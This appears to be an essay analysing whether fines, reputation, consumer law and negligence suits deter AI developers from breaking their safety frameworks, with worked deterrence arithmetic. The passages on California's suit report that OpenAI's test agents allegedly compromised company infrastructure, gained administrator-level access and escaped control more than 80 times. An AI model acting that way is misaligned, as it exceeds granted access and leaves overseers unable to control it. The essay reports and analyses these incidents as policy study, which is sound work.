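In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against the likely punishment. On this view, a penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

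*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of having to pay, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from the breach.

In May 2026 Anthropic put its revenue run rate at over $47 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes, and 3% of a year's revenue is about $1.4 billion. But a run rate projects recent revenue over a whole year, while the European maximum depends on the company's revenue in the previous financial year, which can be much lower for a fast-growing company. If that revenue were $5 billion, the maximum would be $150 million.

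Suppose a developer of this size can release a model a week earlier by skipping a test that its framework requires. Its weekly revenue is about $900 million. If the new model adds 5% to revenue and the company keeps 40% of the extra revenue as profit, skipping the test earns it about $18 million.

A single $1 million fine can't deter a company from skipping the test, even if the company is certain to pay it. With a European maximum of $1.4 billion, a chance of about 1.3% of being fined would be enough. With a maximum of $150 million, the chance would have to be 12%. These figures assume that the Commission imposes the full amount, which it might not do for one missing test.

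The total penalty in the United States also depends on how a court counts violations. If the chance of paying is one in four, California would need to penalise 72 violations at the maximum to offset a gain of $18 million. Skipping one test for one release is unlikely to count as 72 violations. A developer that skips a monthly test for a year may have committed 12 violations, with a maximum total penalty of $12 million in California. In Illinois the maximum might be $34 million, if the court treated the last 11 as later violations.

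The same fine may be enough to deter a late report. If preparing a report on time costs $50,000 and missing the deadline brings a one in four chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $250,000, five times what the company saves. SB 53's penalties therefore work much better for its paperwork duties than for its duty to follow the framework, which can require a company to delay a valuable product.

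Making a company give up its profits has a limited effect because the company keeps them whenever it escapes detection. In the example, a one in four chance of losing the $18 million and paying a $1 million fine costs the company $4.75 million on average, which is less than it gains by skipping the test.

### Small fines and reputation

A fine also officially establishes that a company broke its commitment, and customers, staff and investors may care more about that than about the money. If *q* is the chance that they find out and *R* is what their reaction costs the company, the condition becomes *pF* + *qR* > *G*.

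The gain is still $18 million, the fine $1 million and the chance of paying it one in four. If there is an even chance that the breach becomes public, the reaction has to cost the company at least $35.5 million in profit for the expected losses to match the gain. At the same 40% margin, that is about $89 million of revenue, or 0.2% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's run rate. Only a few customers would have to leave, so small fines could deter a breach if they draw attention to it.

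Evidence from other industries suggests that investors' reaction to misconduct depends on whom the company harmed. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied how British firms' share prices moved when regulators announced penalties for misconduct. The reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they came from misconduct that harmed customers or investors, not third parties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) similarly found that American companies that broke environmental rules lost roughly as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, so almost none of the loss was reputational.

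A missing safeguard against biological weapons mainly endangers third parties, so on this evidence its discovery might do little commercial damage. Lying to customers about how a model handles their data would probably do more. But AI developers also risk losing researchers who care about safety.

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack before anyone had fined it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company promised stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and "significantly more" investment in stopping misbehaviour. Concern for its reputation probably doesn't explain all of this, because officials were also investigating OpenAI and its agents were a danger to the company itself. According to the California Attorney General, the agents had compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level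 access to critical systems.

Besides selling their shares, investors can sue. Under American securities law, a company can owe damages for a materially false statement in the document it files before selling shares, even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone. According to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Such a warning protects the company from shareholders' claims that it hid the danger, but it doesn't make the models safer.

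### Promises that deceive

Consumer law can apply to voluntary promises that no AI statute covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It can also act against unfair practices, which need not involve a promise.

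A false statement about current practice is the easiest to challenge, such as a company's claim that it tests models in isolated environments when it doesn't. A promise to pause in future is harder to challenge, because breaking it doesn't prove that the company was lying when it made the promise. The commission would have a better case if the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after abandoning it. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, is fairly safe from challenge from then on. A company could also argue that buyers of a coding assistant don't choose it for its safeguards against biological weapons.

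The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy. Eight years later, in 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion over what the commission said were violations of the resulting order.

The commission's investigation of AI companies was still at an early stage in mid-October 2026. A spokesperson confirmed it on 30 September, and the commission had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that the subpoenas asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing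 and privacy policies. A deception case would need this mix of documents because investigators have to compare what a company told customers with what it did.

The commission also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. Because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a company may find it hard to tell whether a request from him is law enforcement or political pressure.

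On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children to harm. They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). These cases mostly concern chatbot conversations rather than catastrophic risk, but they test whether a state can hold a developer to its safety assurances. The sums can be large, as Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

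California's Unfair Competition Law favors the state more than SB 53 does. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, whereas liability under the older law depends mainly on whether the public was likely to be deceived. The state is requesting $2,500 per violation from each defendant, IBTimes UK reports, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted a million misled customers against each, the total could reach $5 billion.

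Courts have no single method of counting violations, but the higher totals are plausible. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

Investigators still need evidence. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described only some of the incidents, and only in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office, according to the Associated Press. If the state is right, withholding records has lowered *p* for OpenAI, and a larger maximum fine would not raise it again.

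Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they must show that they lost money or property, and they can't collect its civil penalties. In November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business for an injunction. According to Platkin LLP, the groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they can't reliably control. The law also covers "unlawful" practices, and courts have let private plaintiffs use it to sue over breaches of other statutes that only officials can enforce directly, unless the legislature ruled this out. A group might therefore try to sue over a breach of SB 53, but no court appears to have decided whether it can.

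### Negligence and the published framework

A person injured by a model can sue the developer for negligence. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. A published framework can help prove the failure to take reasonable care, because it shows which dangers the developer foresaw and which precautions it thought sensible.

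Courts differ on when a company's own rules can be used as evidence in a negligence case. California courts have let juries consider an organisation's safety rules as evidence of reasonable care. New York courts refuse to treat a breach of an internal rule as evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A developer that broke a promise to go beyond reasonable care could therefore be worse off in a California court than in a New York one.

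Other developers' practices count as well. If five of six developers monitor their agents around the clock during tests, an injured person can argue that the sixth should have done so too, whatever it promised in its framework. Voluntary safeguards could therefore affect the liability even of companies that never adopted them.

Common practice doesn't settle whether a company is liable, though. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because neither of its two tugs had a working radio, which would have brought a weather warning. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution. AI developers could likewise be held liable for weak safeguards even if such safeguards were standard across the industry.

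Causation may be the hardest thing for victims to prove. If a terrorist uses a model to help make a weapon, the victims have to show that a better filter would have made a difference, and the developer can blame the terrorist. Families have already sued OpenAI for wrongful death over ChatGPT, as Mint notes, but their claims don't establish that the company is liable. The damages from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the developer owns.

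Liability can also discourage developers from making good promises. Suppose two developers leave their test agents unmonitored overnight and have the same accident. One had promised constant monitoring, and the other had promised nothing. They took equal care, but the injured person can use the first developer's promise as evidence against it. Its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less in future, even if it plans to increase monitoring.

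In 1998 an activist sued Nike under California's consumer laws over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that the statements were commercial speech, so Nike could be liable if they were false. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. It also declined to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002 and did not publish another until 2005.

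Companies may likewise be less candid about the risks of AI if their warnings are quoted in lawsuits. The complaint by Public Citizen and its allies quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", along with a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Judges and regulators need developers to be candid about such risks.

Courts could reduce this problem by following New York's approach and ignoring promises that go beyond reasonable care. Developers could then set themselves harder goals without helping plaintiffs. But a broken promise may be the best evidence available to someone it injured, and SB 53 gives that person no right of their own to sue.
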